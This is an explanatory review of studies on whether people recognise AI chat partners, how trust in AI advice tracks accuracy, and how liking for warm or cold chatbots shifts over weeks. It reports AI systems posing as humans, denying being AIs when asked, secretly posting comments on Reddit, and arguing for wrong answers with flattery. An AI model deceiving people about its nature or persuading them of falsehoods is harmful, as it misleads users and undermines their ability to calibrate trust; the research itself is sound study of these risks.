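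Participants sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the AI. Both relationships lasted seven days, but measured in messages, the one with the AI was much longer. Participants chose how many messages to send, so the extra length may be a result of the higher trust.

Some participants doubted that their AI partner was human, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided that it was human after all. The AI also made glaring mistakes, such as forgetting a participant's name or introducing itself a second time. Participants noticed these mistakes but accepted excuses like "Sorry, I am so forgetful today" and did not become suspicious. One participant asked the partner whether he was using AI to write his answers, because they seemed so nice and caring. The partner replied that he was typing between work projects. The participant believed him and later became "really convinced"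 that he was a software developer who missed his parents.

### Hindsight or unused evidence

The researchers then revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty of the 22 participants chose correctly, which would happen about once in 16,500 tries if they were all guessing. Gressel and colleagues find this paradoxical because the same people had trusted the AI more. They think the most likely explanation is *hindsight bias*, the tendency to feel, after learning an outcome, that the signs were clear all along. On this account, participants looked back at oddities they had overlooked or excused and now saw them as signs of a machine.

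Hindsight bias can explain why people feel they knew all along but not, by itself, why they chose the right partner. They had learned that one partner was an AI, but not which. If both had seemed equally odd, people looking back with suspicion would have picked the human half the time. So participants must have remembered some real difference between the two, though they had not used it to identify the AI until someone asked. The two explanations overlap, because people can only reinterpret oddities that were there to begin with.

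The evidence could have been strong enough to answer the final question but too weak to arouse suspicion during the week. An accuracy of 91% in choosing between two partners corresponds to a strength of about $D = 1.9$ in the previous section's formula for accumulated evidence. If the scores follow bell curves, an AI is about six times ($e^{D^2/2}$) as likely as a human to produce the messages of a typical AI partner. Someone who started the week thinking there was a 1% chance that their partner was an AI would have ended it at about 6%.

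The announcement may also have given away the answer by describing the AI as "designed to build trust". Participants had just rated the AI as the more trustworthy partner on average, so anyone who picked the partner who had tried harder to win them over would usually have been right, even without noticing anything machine-like. A neutral announcement would have better tested what they had noticed during the week.

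The 91% is far above the 27% that interrogators achieved against GPT-4.5 in five minutes, but the extra time is only one possible reason. The studies used different models, the announcement contained a hint, and the human partners were working through an agenda, whereas the human witnesses in the Turing test were trying to prove they were human.

Outside a study, people can stop replying to someone who seems strange. These participants had to write to both partners every day to qualify for payment, so they could stop only by withdrawing, and some of the ten who left may have done so because a partner seemed strange. The partners also introduced themselves as part of the study team, which probably made them more credible than strangers.

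Gressel and colleagues argue that their well-educated sample was probably harder to fool than the usual targets of scams. But the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their regular work. An AI that earns more trust than they did might not earn more than an experienced scammer would, let alone a friend.

The researchers measured trust only at the end, so the study doesn't show how it changed over the week. The AI's lead may have grown all week, or it may have been largest on the first day and then shrunk, as the warm chatbot's lead did in Kirk and colleagues' month of chats. Participants also didn't report their doubts daily, so we can't tell whether longer acquaintance made them more or less suspicious.

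### When people become suspicious on their own

In *Are you an AI?*, Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) analysed 75,777 WhatsApp conversations from an Indian crisis helpline staffed by human counsellors. In 1,157 of them, or 1.5%, clients said without being prompted that they suspected they were talking to an AI. Almost all of these suspicions were false alarms, although Shah and colleagues can't rule out that a few counsellors secretly used AI, or that some clients were reacting to the automated messages that open many chats.

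Suspicion usually came early. Of the clients who voiced it, 39% first did so in the first quarter of the conversation, 30% in the second, 18% in the third and 13% in the last. Conversations averaged about 29 messages, so a quarter was roughly seven. We would expect the opposite pattern if suspicion grew as clients noticed more oddities. Perhaps people inclined to wonder ask straight away, and the automated openings probably add to the early cases.

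Later suspicions were more often a response to something the counsellor did. A language model labelled the conversations and found no clear trigger for 61% of suspicions in the first quarter, compared with 44 to 50% after that. The most common triggers it found were unanswered questions and repetitive replies. These labels are rough, because human annotators often disagreed about what had made a client suspicious.

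Counsellors reassured clients in 84% of cases, after which 55% of clients became less suspicious and another 28% moved on. The clients were right to believe their counsellors, but an AI posing as a person would offer the same reassurance. Gressel and colleagues tested this by asking three models playing the texting partner whether they were AIs. They put five versions of the question to each model 20 times and never got an admission. If a human and an AI would both deny being an AI, the denial has a likelihood ratio of 1 in Bayes' rule and should not change anyone's mind.

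The helpline figure also leaves out everyone who wondered but said nothing. *RealityTest* (2026), a study by a UK government research team, surveyed a representative sample of 503 people in the UK. Of these, 62.6% recalled having been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, nearly always in customer service. The researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries imaginary conversations in which they were starting to wonder, and asked what they would say next to find out. Only 31% of the replies were direct questions about whether the partner was an AI. Another 18% were questions about the partner's life, 11% were requests for something an AI might be unable to do, such as a video call, and 37% contained no explicit test. Direct questions were less common in dating scenarios, probably because they could insult a real match.

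Because so many people keep quiet, a lack of complaints is weak evidence that nobody suspected anything. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* quotes the researchers' draft as saying that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, count 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, so although the experiment lasted four months, people in nearly every thread saw a single AI comment, typically a little over 200 words long.

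When people say they suspect a text is AI-written, it may be impossible to check whether they are right. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews that accuse a book of being AI-written, and leaves open whether the reviewers recognised AI text or misjudged a human author.

### How quickly people say they realised in video calls

Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, had 200 people make a video call to an AI with a synthetic face and voice, without telling them beforehand that it was an AI. Participants had to stay for at least ten minutes while they chatted, did a mock job interview, planned a party or made up a story. They then reported how long it had taken them to realise that they were talking to an AI:

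| Reported time to realisation | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Under 10 seconds | 80.5% |
| 10 to 30 seconds | 13.0% |
| 30 to 60 seconds | 2.0% |
| 1 to 2 minutes | 0.5% |
| 2 to 5 minutes | 0% |
| Over 5 minutes | 3.0% |
| Did not realise | 1.0% |

Most of the cues people mentioned were things they could see or hear. Unnatural movement made up 18% of the coded cues, voice 16%, odd facial expressions 11%, an overly perfect appearance 11% and badly synchronised lips about 10%. The AI also took 3.8 seconds on average to start answering, compared with about a quarter of a second between speakers in ordinary English conversation. Participants were more likely to rate the AI's words "very realistic" than its face or voice. A week of texting can raise less suspicion than ten seconds of video, perhaps because a texting partner has no visible face or audible voice.

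The reported times are less reliable than they look, because Barrington and colleagues told participants that they had been talking to an AI before asking when they had realised it. Hindsight bias is a more serious problem here than in the texting study, since these participants had to recall when they realised, and their answers could not be checked. One person who chose "over 5 minutes" wrote that the mouth and face had given it away "from the very beginning". That person may have noticed the odd mouth at once and only concluded much later that it belonged to an AI, but a single question about realising can't distinguish the first suspicion from the conclusion.

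People can also misremember details in ways that fit what they now know. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 29.5% of a control group of 509 people reported seeing a label identifying their partner as an AI, although they saw none. Nearly all of them knew they had been talking to a chatbot, and some may have inferred the label from that.

Even if we accept the times, we don't know how many people would have mistaken a human with a poor connection for an AI, because nobody in the video experiment talked to a real person.

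### Whether experience with chatbots helps

People who have used chatbots for months or years might learn to spot one without a warning. No study has tested this over days of conversation, and the evidence from shorter tasks is mixed.

People who often write with language models can be much better than others at telling AI articles from human ones. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) reports that five such annotators correctly identified 92.7% of the articles by GPT-4o and mistook only 3.3% of the human ones for AI. Four others, who did not use the models for writing, identified 56.7% and mistook 52.5%, so they were close to guessing. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, while the frequent users knew which particular words the model overused. With only nine annotators, these averages could be some way off, but the gap is too wide to dismiss.

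General use of language models seems to help less. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games, neither frequent chatbot use nor knowledge of language models had a consistent effect. Their earlier test, *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), also found no effect of chatbot use, though people who knew more about language models did better. In a follow-up, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), age was the only demographic factor that predicted accuracy. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) found that people who used language models more often were no better at recognising the models' writing.

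The type of experience may explain some of this disagreement. Someone who regularly edits a model's drafts learns its stylistic habits, while someone who asks it for recipes may pay little attention to them. Practice at detection may also help, since accuracy in the 2023 test rose with the number of games a person had played (p < .001), though the later five-minute games showed no consistent benefit.

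Experience may not lead people to ask better questions, either. In *RealityTest*, people with more AI experience were more likely to ask directly whether they were talking to an AI. They were less likely to try a jailbreak, although jailbreaks were among the more successful strategies in the five-minute games.

Familiarity with AI could still make people more likely to suspect it, which in Bayes' rule means a higher starting probability. They would then catch more machines without getting any better at reading the evidence, but they would also suspect more humans. On the crisis helpline, the share of conversations in which a client suspected an AI rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. The counsellors were human throughout, so all of these suspicions were false alarms. Shah and colleagues did not measure clients' chatbot use, but they expect suspicion to keep growing as people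 become more familiar with AI.

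## Whether trust comes to match accuracy over repeated conversations

Using an AI assistant repeatedly should give people a chance to learn how often its advice is right. But whether they learn this depends on what they find out about the advice after each conversation, and they often find out very little.

### What calibration requires

To calibrate their trust in an advisor, a person must estimate the advisor's accuracy, get evidence that can change the estimate, and use the estimate to make a decision. A simple model of an ideal learner shows how these steps are related.

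Suppose someone begins with as much trust in an assistant as if they had already seen it give $a$ right answers and $b$ wrong ones. They then check some more of its answers and find $r$ right and $w$ wrong. Their new estimate is

$$\text{expected accuracy} = \frac{a+r}{a+b+r+w}$$

The standard Bayesian rule for learning a proportion counts a person's earlier belief as imaginary observations. Someone whose starting belief is equivalent to having seen 8 right answers and 2 wrong ones expects 80% accuracy. After four errors in a row, they expect 8/14, or 57%. If they see four correct answers instead, they expect 86%, and if they see two of each, 71%.

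If someone starts out expecting the assistant to be right 80% of the time, four errors lower that expectation by 23 points, while four successes raise it by only 6. Someone who starts with high trust has little room to gain more, so a reputation can be easier to lose than to improve even when people learn sensibly. Someone who can't tell right answers from wrong ones can't learn from the assistant's errors or successes, so they will still expect 80% however many conversations they have.

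The person then has to act on the estimate. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the advisor disagrees with the person, and their errors are unrelated. The person should switch to the advisor's answer if they think the advisor is more likely to be right. If they expect the advisor to be right 57% of the time, they should switch when they are 55% sure of their own answer but not when they are 95% sure.

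Expected accuracy therefore differs from the *persuasion rate*, the share of people who end up choosing the advisor's answer. If everyone in a group expects the advisor to be right 57% of the time, the persuasion rate could still be near 100% on a question they know nothing about and near zero on one they know well. The advisor's arguments may also change people's minds, whatever they think of its record.

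### Five conversations, with and without feedback

Jones and colleagues tested this with short conversations about questions that have a correct answer. In their first experiment, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. Half the questions were about physics and the rest about probability, logic and general facts. One question was whether a billiard ball or an Earth shrunk to the same size would be smoother. The students got 49% right, about the same as guessing.

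Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned it. The instructions called it "an advisor" and warned that it might be wrong. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three versions. In the first four conversations, the helpful version always argued for the correct answer, the mixed version did so half the time, and the unhelpful version never did. After each conversation, the student answered the question again and then learned the correct answer.

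The student had felt especially sure of their answers to the first four questions, but two of those answers were wrong. The assistant agreed with two of the four answers and disagreed with the other two. The fifth question, which was the test, was one the student had felt unsure about. The assistant always argued against the student's original answer to it, so the assistant was right for about half the students.

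On this final question, the helpful assistant persuaded 95% of students, the mixed one 80% and the unhelpful one 61%. The helpful and unhelpful assistants differed significantly (p = .005), but the mixed assistant did not differ significantly from either.

Some students would have switched answers without being persuaded, because they had so little confidence in their original answer. Jones and colleagues therefore compared persuasion with a chance baseline of $(1-c)/2$, where $c$ is the student's original confidence as a fraction. This baseline ranges from 0 for a student who is certain ($c = 1$) to 50% for one who has no idea ($c = 0$). Average confidence on the final question was 21%, so the baseline was about 40%. The unhelpful assistant's persuasion rate of 61% was significantly higher than the baseline (p = .007), even though the students had just seen it get four questions wrong.

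Whether 61% was too high depends on what the students believed at the start. On the same reading of the scale, a confidence of 21% means the student thought their own answer was about 60% likely to be right. The ideal learner above, who expects 57% after four errors, would keep their own answer because 57% is just below 60%. A slightly more trusting learner would switch, while a learner with a weaker starting belief would expect less than 50% and do the opposite of what the assistant advised. The 61% alone doesn't prove that the students learned badly, but they clearly did not treat the assistant as always wrong.

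In the second experiment, 128 other students did the same thing without learning the correct answers. The helpful assistant persuaded 90% on the final question, the mixed one 88% and the unhelpful one 89%. The rate of persuasion did not change systematically from one conversation to the next. These students followed an assistant that had been wrong every time about as readily as students in the first experiment followed one they knew had been right every time.

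The students without feedback could detect some errors. During the first four conversations, when the assistant disagreed with them, the helpful version persuaded them 83% of the time and the unhelpful version 53%. Jones and colleagues think the students were resisting particular false claims, because a similar gap appeared in the first conversation, before the assistant had any record. The students had some evidence that the assistant was wrong but didn't use it to lower their estimate of the assistant. Perhaps they were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

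### Changing the minds of people who are sure

The first two experiments took place at different times, so they could have differed in more than feedback. The final question was also one on which students were easy to sway. Jones and colleagues' third experiment addressed both problems by randomly assigning 420 students to get feedback or not, and by ending with the question each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant always argued for the wrong answer to that question. About half the students had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint that named an answer.

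| Advice and feedback | Persuaded after four correct answers | Persuaded after four errors |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

When people received feedback, the assistant's record again affected how many of them it persuaded (p < .001). Without feedback, the assistant that had always been wrong persuaded more people than the one that had always been right, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .35). The chance baseline was only about 3% this time because the students had been very sure of their answers.

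The 67% who gave up a correct answer for the assistant's wrong one had good reasons to. Feedback had shown them that the assistant had been right four times out of four, and that two of their own four confident answers had been wrong. Someone with well-calibrated trust will sometimes accept a wrong answer from a reliable advisor, so the switch isn't necessarily a failure of calibration. The students' own record was equally poor in both feedback groups, so it can't explain why 67% followed one assistant and 21% the other.

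If a conversation builds a relationship in which trust can grow, the assistant's record should matter more in conversations than in hints. The gap was larger in percentage points, at 46 for conversations and 19 for hints, but similar in odds, which Jones and colleagues used for their planned test (p = .57). The record also had a larger effect on how far students' confidence moved in conversations, though this difference was barely significant (p = .049). Conversations were much more persuasive than hints overall, but students may have learned about both advisors in the same way, by noticing whether the recommended answer turned out to be right.

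This experiment gives weak evidence that repetition alone can change trust. Among students who talked to the helpful assistant without feedback, persuasion rose from 65% in the first conversation to 100% in the fourth. The gap between the helpful and unhelpful assistants also grew over those conversations (p = .006), as it would if people were learning without feedback. But the 100% comes from only 18 cases, and persuasion by the helpful assistant fell to 38% on the final question. If students had learned which assistant to trust, the helpful one should have kept some advantage on that question.

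### Where trust starts

In most of the groups Jones and colleagues studied, students' trust in the assistant was high from the first conversation and fell only when feedback exposed errors. The researchers had expected students to be wary at first and to defer to the assistant once it had proved reliable.

The fourth experiment measured this more directly, with 263 decision-makers recruited through Prolific. Everyone received feedback, and people were as confident about the final question as about the earlier ones, which made it easier to compare persuasion in the first and last conversations. The advisor was either GPT-5 or another participant, and had been right in either two or all four of the earlier conversations.

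When GPT-5 disagreed with someone in the first conversation, it persuaded them 83% of the time. On the final question, the rate was 90% after a perfect record and 55% after a mixed one. The rise from 83% to 90% was not statistically significant (p = .22), but this comparison probably understates the gain, because GPT-5 was arguing for the truth in 80% of the first-conversation cases and only about half of the final ones, and true answers were easier to defend. In an exploratory comparison of more similar cases, the rate rose from 74% to 90% (p = .041), but the rise was uncertain under another adjustment for truth (p = .098). People probably gain some trust from a good record, but less than they lose from a mixed one. The ideal learner's estimate also falls more after a mixed record than it rises after a perfect one.

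A good record did little to make human advisors more persuasive. They persuaded 50% of people in the first conversation, and on the final question they persuaded 51% after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one (p = .50 for the difference between records). These advisors were ordinary participants whom the researchers had told to argue for an assigned answer, which in 48% of conversations was the opposite of their own. Even when defending the truth, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for GPT-5. One claimed that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. A listener who hears a bad reason for a correct answer may think the advisor was right by luck. The result might be very different for a doctor or an experienced colleague.

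Participants did not know whether their advisor was a person or a machine. Of those who had talked to GPT-5, 94% correctly judged their advisor to be an AI, but 53% of those who had talked to a human also thought their advisor was an AI. The speed and length of GPT-5's messages could have revealed that it was an AI.

### What people say about an advisor and what they do

Participants' ratings of their advisor after the last conversation often reflected its record better than their choices did. In the first experiment, students rated how likely they would be to follow the assistant's advice in a real situation, giving the unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 and the helpful one 4.1. Yet 61% of those with the unhelpful assistant had just adopted its answer. They also thought it quite likely that someone had instructed the assistant to argue for wrong answers (5.9 out of 7), but honest mistakes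 almost as likely (5.7).

In the second experiment, students without feedback correctly judged that the helpful assistant had been wrong less often than the other two (3.0 compared with 4.0 for each), although all three had persuaded them equally. These students therefore seemed to be beginning to calibrate their trust when judged by their opinions, but not when judged by their choices.

The ratings were not consistently accurate, though. In the third experiment, students without feedback rated the unhelpful assistant as more deceptive, but their estimates of how often it was wrong were inaccurate. Because participants gave their ratings only once, the data cannot show whether their opinions changed gradually or after a single bad answer.

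### Many encounters or long ones

The conversations in the first experiment averaged little over a minute, so a student spent only about six minutes in total with the assistant. The experiments therefore test how the number of conversations affects trust, not how their length does. All five conversations took place in one session.

We can learn little from the length of individual conversations, because students chose it themselves, and those who disagree with an assistant may argue for longer. In the second experiment, each additional message was associated with about 15% lower odds of persuasion (p = .049), but there was no relationship in the fourth (p = .65).

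Over the five conversations, the assistant also became more likely to openly give up its assigned position. Across the experiments, it did so in 0.8% of first conversations and 9.0% of fifth ones. Jones and colleagues suggest that models may follow instructions less well as the text they are working from gets longer. Another reason is that the final question in the third experiment always required the assistant to defend a false answer to someone who was sure of the true one. Some of people's resistance in the last conversation may therefore have come from the assistant giving up its position.

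Five encounters are also too few to learn how accurate most real assistants are, because they are sometimes right and sometimes wrong. An advisor with 60% accuracy has a 13% chance of getting four questions right in a row, and one with 80% accuracy has a 41% chance. Someone who has seen four correct answers therefore cannot be sure which advisor they have, even with perfect feedback.

### How people can learn without feedback

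Two older studies found that people could learn how good an advisor was without finding out the correct answers. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, gave people far more practice than Jones and colleagues did. Their 46 participants saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second and judged which had more. They then heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisors and could revise their answer. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60% of the time. Each participant encountered each advisor about 100 times. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half heard no tone.

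The more accurate advisors moved people's confidence further, whether or not participants received feedback. Participants without feedback also tended to rate the more accurate advisors as more competent, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .07). With only 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit of feedback, but it shows that people can learn something about advisors' accuracy without feedback.

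Pescetelli and Yeung think that people use their own judgments as a substitute for feedback. If you are fairly sure of your answer and the advisor disagrees, the advisor is probably wrong. If your accuracy is $p$ and the advisor's is $q$, and your errors are unrelated, the two of you will agree on a two-option question with probability

$$A = pq + (1-p)(1-q)$$

A participant and an advisor agree when both are right or both are wrong. The researchers adjusted the dots task to keep participants about 70% accurate. At that accuracy, a participant agrees 62% of the time with an advisor who is 80% accurate and 54% of the time with one who is 60% accurate, so a 20-point difference in accuracy produces an 8-point difference in agreement.

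The difference in how often the advisors agree with a person is hard to notice in a few encounters. After five encounters with each advisor, the observed difference would typically be off by about 31 points, enough to hide the real one. After 100, it would be off by about 7. People can judge advisors better by giving more weight to disagreements when they feel sure of their own answers, and Pescetelli and Yeung believe they do this. But the researchers saw no notable changes during the experiment, so it is unclear how many encounters people needed.

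The same formula shows why this method could not have worked in Jones and colleagues' experiments. They chose the first four questions so that each student had been right about exactly half. With $p = 0.5$, agreement is 50% whatever the value of $q$, and the helpful and unhelpful assistants both agreed with students on two of the four questions. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that this design could have blocked this kind of learning. Their result therefore shows what happens when people's own knowledge is no guide, which is probably common when they ask an assistant about something unfamiliar, but it does not show that people can never calibrate their trust without feedback. A specialist who asks about their own field has a much higher $p$ and a better chance of noticing a bad advisor.

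The form of the advice may also matter. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, also found that reputations form quickly and that a good one may be easier to lose than to gain. In their task, as Jones and colleagues describe it, people guessed the years of historical events and received another person's estimate along with a range. A very wide range suggests that the advisor doesn't know. An estimate of 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution is obviously wrong, while a close one may jog the person's memory. A bare choice between A and B offers none of these clues. An assistant that can talk may be able to explain away an implausible answer.

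Learning from agreement can lead people to trust inaccurate advisors. In a second experiment with another 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung varied how often advisors agreed with the participant separately from how often they were right. An agreeable but inaccurate advisor shared many of the participant's mistakes. Participants without feedback rated agreeable advisors as more competent, and accuracy made no detectable difference to their ratings. Agreement also influenced their decisions more than accuracy did, though accuracy had a small effect (p = .05). Even participants who received feedback gave advisors extra credit for agreeing with them.

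These participants' decisions reflected the advisors' accuracy better than their ratings did, the reverse of what Jones and colleagues found. So we can't assume that either opinions or behaviour is generally the better sign of what someone has learned.

If people judge a chatbot in the same way, using one that usually agrees with them for a long time could increase their trust without making that trust more accurate. Flattery may work similarly. It was the tactic most strongly associated with persuasion in Jones and colleagues' transcripts, and assistants that flattered the student in their first message had about 2.5 times the odds of success. The researchers did not assign flattery at random, so they cannot say that it caused the difference.

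### Months and years of use

Studies that follow people for longer come closer to ordinary use but give up much of this experimental control. Kahr and colleagues have done both kinds of study. In *It Seems Smart, but It Acts Stupid*, from 2023, they randomly assigned people a more or less accurate AI model, with or without human-like explanations, for a series of legal decisions. A later experiment compared early errors in such a series with late ones. According to de Jong, the laboratory work shows that trust changes with the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and the timing of its errors. An AI's average accuracy may not be enough to predict how much people will trust it, because the same number of errors can affect trust differently depending on when they occur.

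For *Good Performance Isn't Enough to Trust AI* (2025), Kahr and colleagues interviewed logistics experts who had worked with an AI planning system for several years, some of them since its introduction. The experts came to trust the system even though they could clearly describe its flaws. Users who know where a system fails may find it easier to rely on elsewhere, because they know when to check it.

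Inconsistent behaviour and frequent attempts to improve the system interfered with this trust. Even an ideal learner would have the same difficulty, because each update makes some of their past experience less relevant. Someone who has used a product for three years may have only a few weeks' experience of the current version.

The experts also overrode some correct AI decisions to protect their colleagues' well-being. A plan can be correct by the system's measure and still be hard on the person who has to carry it out, so an override may reflect a different goal rather than doubts about accuracy. A researcher who counted overrides would have recorded these as a lack of trust.

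These interviews are good evidence about what long use involves, including issues that a six-minute experiment would miss, but weaker evidence about how trust changed. The experts had to recall what they had thought years earlier, and there was no comparison group. People who disliked the system enough to leave the job may not have been available to interview. The study also did not compare each expert's reliance with the system's accuracy, so it can't show whether they trusted it the right amount.

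Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over about six months. Daily use of AI rose from 52% in the first survey to 96% in the third. Participants also attempted four maths problems of increasing difficulty, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with several constraints, and their accuracy was 95%, 81%, 67% and 48%. On the hardest problem, the share who believed their solution was correct was about 35 percentage points higher than the share who were correct.

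These falling percentages compare problems of different difficulty, so they don't establish a decline over six months. They also measure the accuracy of the answers people submitted, not of ChatGPT's advice, so they don't directly measure how well trust matched the accuracy of that advice. The survey asked people how sure they were of the solution only if they had used ChatGPT on that problem, so the 35-point gap may compare two different groups.

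The design is also too weak to show that six months of use caused any change. The three surveys had 21, 36 and 23 participants, and people left and joined in between. Hümmer and colleagues call the study a pilot, and it had no control group or statistical tests. With 23 people, a single answer moves a percentage by more than four points. The increase in daily use is large enough to take seriously, but it could partly reflect who answered each time, or a general spread of AI at the university. The study still gives a plausible picture of people who use AI heavily and overestimate their answers to the hardest questions.

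Zelun Tony Zhang's doctoral thesis on AI decision support found that people were especially likely to rely on AI too much when decisions were hard and after repeated interactions. This fits the idea that people gain trust faster than they learn about a system's errors. It also suggests that the flat persuasion rates in Jones and colleagues' second experiment may not hold for every task. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) point out in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise* that people struggle to judge an AI's accuracy on unfamiliar material. This can also stop trust from recovering after an error, because people can't tell when the system is doing well again.

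People's ability to judge AI advice may change with long use. De Jong argues that studies of trust and reliance can miss whether professionals are keeping their ability to reason independently. In the agreement formula, a loss of skill lowers $p$, which makes good and bad advisors harder to tell apart. A doctor who lost skill over years of reviewing AI diagnoses would have more experience of the system but be less able to learn from that experience. De Jong leaves open whether this loss of skill has happened.

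### How much feedback people get outside experiments

Jones and colleagues gave people either an immediate, authoritative correction or none. Feedback in ordinary use is usually somewhere in between. A programmer may learn within seconds that a suggested command doesn't run, but someone who takes career advice may wait years and still not know whether a different choice would have been better. Questions about history or relationships may never have a settled answer. Two people who have had the same number of sessions can therefore have very different amounts of evidence about an assistant's accuracy.

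Even people who learn of an error do not always trust the system less. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland or Austria, about *hallucinations*, outputs that sound plausible but are false. Of these people, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss.

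Keeping the same level of trust could be reasonable for someone who had expected errors from the start, as some respondents said they had. Others may never have noticed one, since only 68% of those who used language models said they had encountered a hallucination. Another 14% were unsure, including one who wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". The survey relied on people's own accounts and did not measure whether they acted on fewer answers afterwards. About 11% said they adjusted their trust to the situation, for example by relying on an answer when a mistake wouldn't matter and being more careful at work.

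The survey itself seems to have given a few respondents the missing feedback. It included an example of a hallucination, and Ryser and colleagues think that two people who had not known about hallucinations lost trust when they saw it. One had already used ChatGPT to summarise many texts and wondered whether to stop using it altogether.

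## How liking, closeness and perceived competence change over days and weeks

People's enjoyment of talking to a chatbot can change even if the chatbot does not, so their first impression of how likeable it is may not last. That impression might seem more reliable than a first impression of accuracy, because people can tell whether they enjoy a conversation without knowing the right answers, which they often never learn.

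### Why a first impression may not last

Novelty wears off. A joke or a show of concern that surprises someone on Monday may seem routine by Friday, and psychologists call this weakening response to something repeated *habituation*. Familiarity works the other way, because people learn what a chatbot is good for and feel more at ease with it. A simple model puts the two together. Let $R_n$ be a person's rating after session $n$:

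$$R_n = q + a f^{\,n-1} + b\,(1 - g^{\,n-1})$$

Here $q$ is the rating without either effect, $a$ is the boost from novelty, and $b$ is the boost that familiarity eventually adds. The numbers $f$ and $g$ lie between 0 and 1, and smaller values make novelty fade or familiarity grow faster. The first rating is $q + a$, and after many sessions the rating approaches $q + b$. The first rating doesn't depend on $b$, so someone who sees only that rating can't tell whether later ones will be higher or lower. In the terms of *Long-term Measurements* (2026), familiarity would be a *longitudinal effect*, one that grows or appears only with longer use.

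Research on addiction distinguishes *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out or continue. The two usually go together, but people can keep reaching for their phones while enjoying them less and less. After a month with a chatbot, people may therefore give different answers to "Did you enjoy that?" and "Would you miss it?"

### A month with warmer and colder chatbots

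In their month-long trial with 2,028 UK adults, Kirk and colleagues measured both liking and wanting. They trained a *steering vector*, a set of numbers that makes a model's replies warmer when added to the model's internal activity and colder when subtracted from it. They applied it to Meta's Llama-3.1-70B model at five strengths from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest), with 0 leaving the model unchanged.

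Steering suits a long study because users can't easily change a steered model's manner by asking. When the researchers simulated users asking a model to act more like a close friend or more like a tool, models given written style instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale. The steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point, at settings slightly stronger than those in the trial. So the warm chatbots probably stayed about as warm in week four as in week one.

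The warm versions' lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so slightly more than half of the change came from rising ratings of the cold versions.

These figures come from a model that fits a straight line to each group, so they can't show whether the lead was still shrinking at the end or had levelled off after the first week. If the lines continued, the lead would disappear around session 32, in the seventh week, but nobody has tested that.

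Kirk and colleagues attribute the falling ratings to habituation, but that doesn't explain why ratings of the cold versions rose by a similar amount. People who talk to one chatbot every day may also come to see its manner as normal, whether warm or cold, and rate it less extremely. If so, someone who tried both versions on the last day might still have preferred the warm one as strongly as on the first. Each participant used only one version, so we can't tell from their ratings whether this is true.

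By contrast, helpfulness ratings for the warm and cold versions differed by only 0.2 points on average (p = .83), and no clear gap opened over the month. People seem to have changed their view of how entertaining the chatbot was, but their view of its practical value stayed much the same.

The topic of conversation also mattered. The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics and half to debate UK policy. Emotional conversations started 2.6 points ahead in engagingness but lost 0.22 points of that lead per session, which would put them about 1.6 points behind by session 20. A gap that small could be noise, but emotional conversations may have gone from more engaging than policy debates on the first day to less engaging on the last.

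### Wanting more of something people like less

Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, a feeling Kirk and colleagues call *separation distress*. Ratings averaged 6 points higher with the warm versions. They rose by 1.9 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warm ones (p = .045). Based on the fitted slopes, the gap between warm and cold grew from about 5 points in the first week to about 7 in the fourth.

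By contrast, participants' sense that the chatbot understood them fell by 1.7 points a week overall. It was 10 points higher with the warm versions but also fell faster with them. So the relationship was becoming harder to leave without becoming closer the way a friendship normally does.

The rise in sadness calls for some caution because most of it came in the last week. On the first three Fridays, participants faced a weekend without the chatbot, but on the fourth they were losing it for good, along with a paid daily task. Although the wording of the question stayed the same, the rise could therefore reflect a reaction to the ending rather than an attachment that grew week by week. The ending is less likely to explain the difference between the warm and cold groups, because both faced it.

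At the end of the study, Kirk and colleagues also tested whether participants would spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot when they could leave at once, and 44% did. These participants had reported much more separation distress than those who left (66 points compared with 36). But on average, people were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the warm versions than to the cold ones, partly because many said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 16% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2 to 4% for the other versions.

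To see whether liking and wanting separated within individuals, the researchers sorted people by whether each was rising or falling:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

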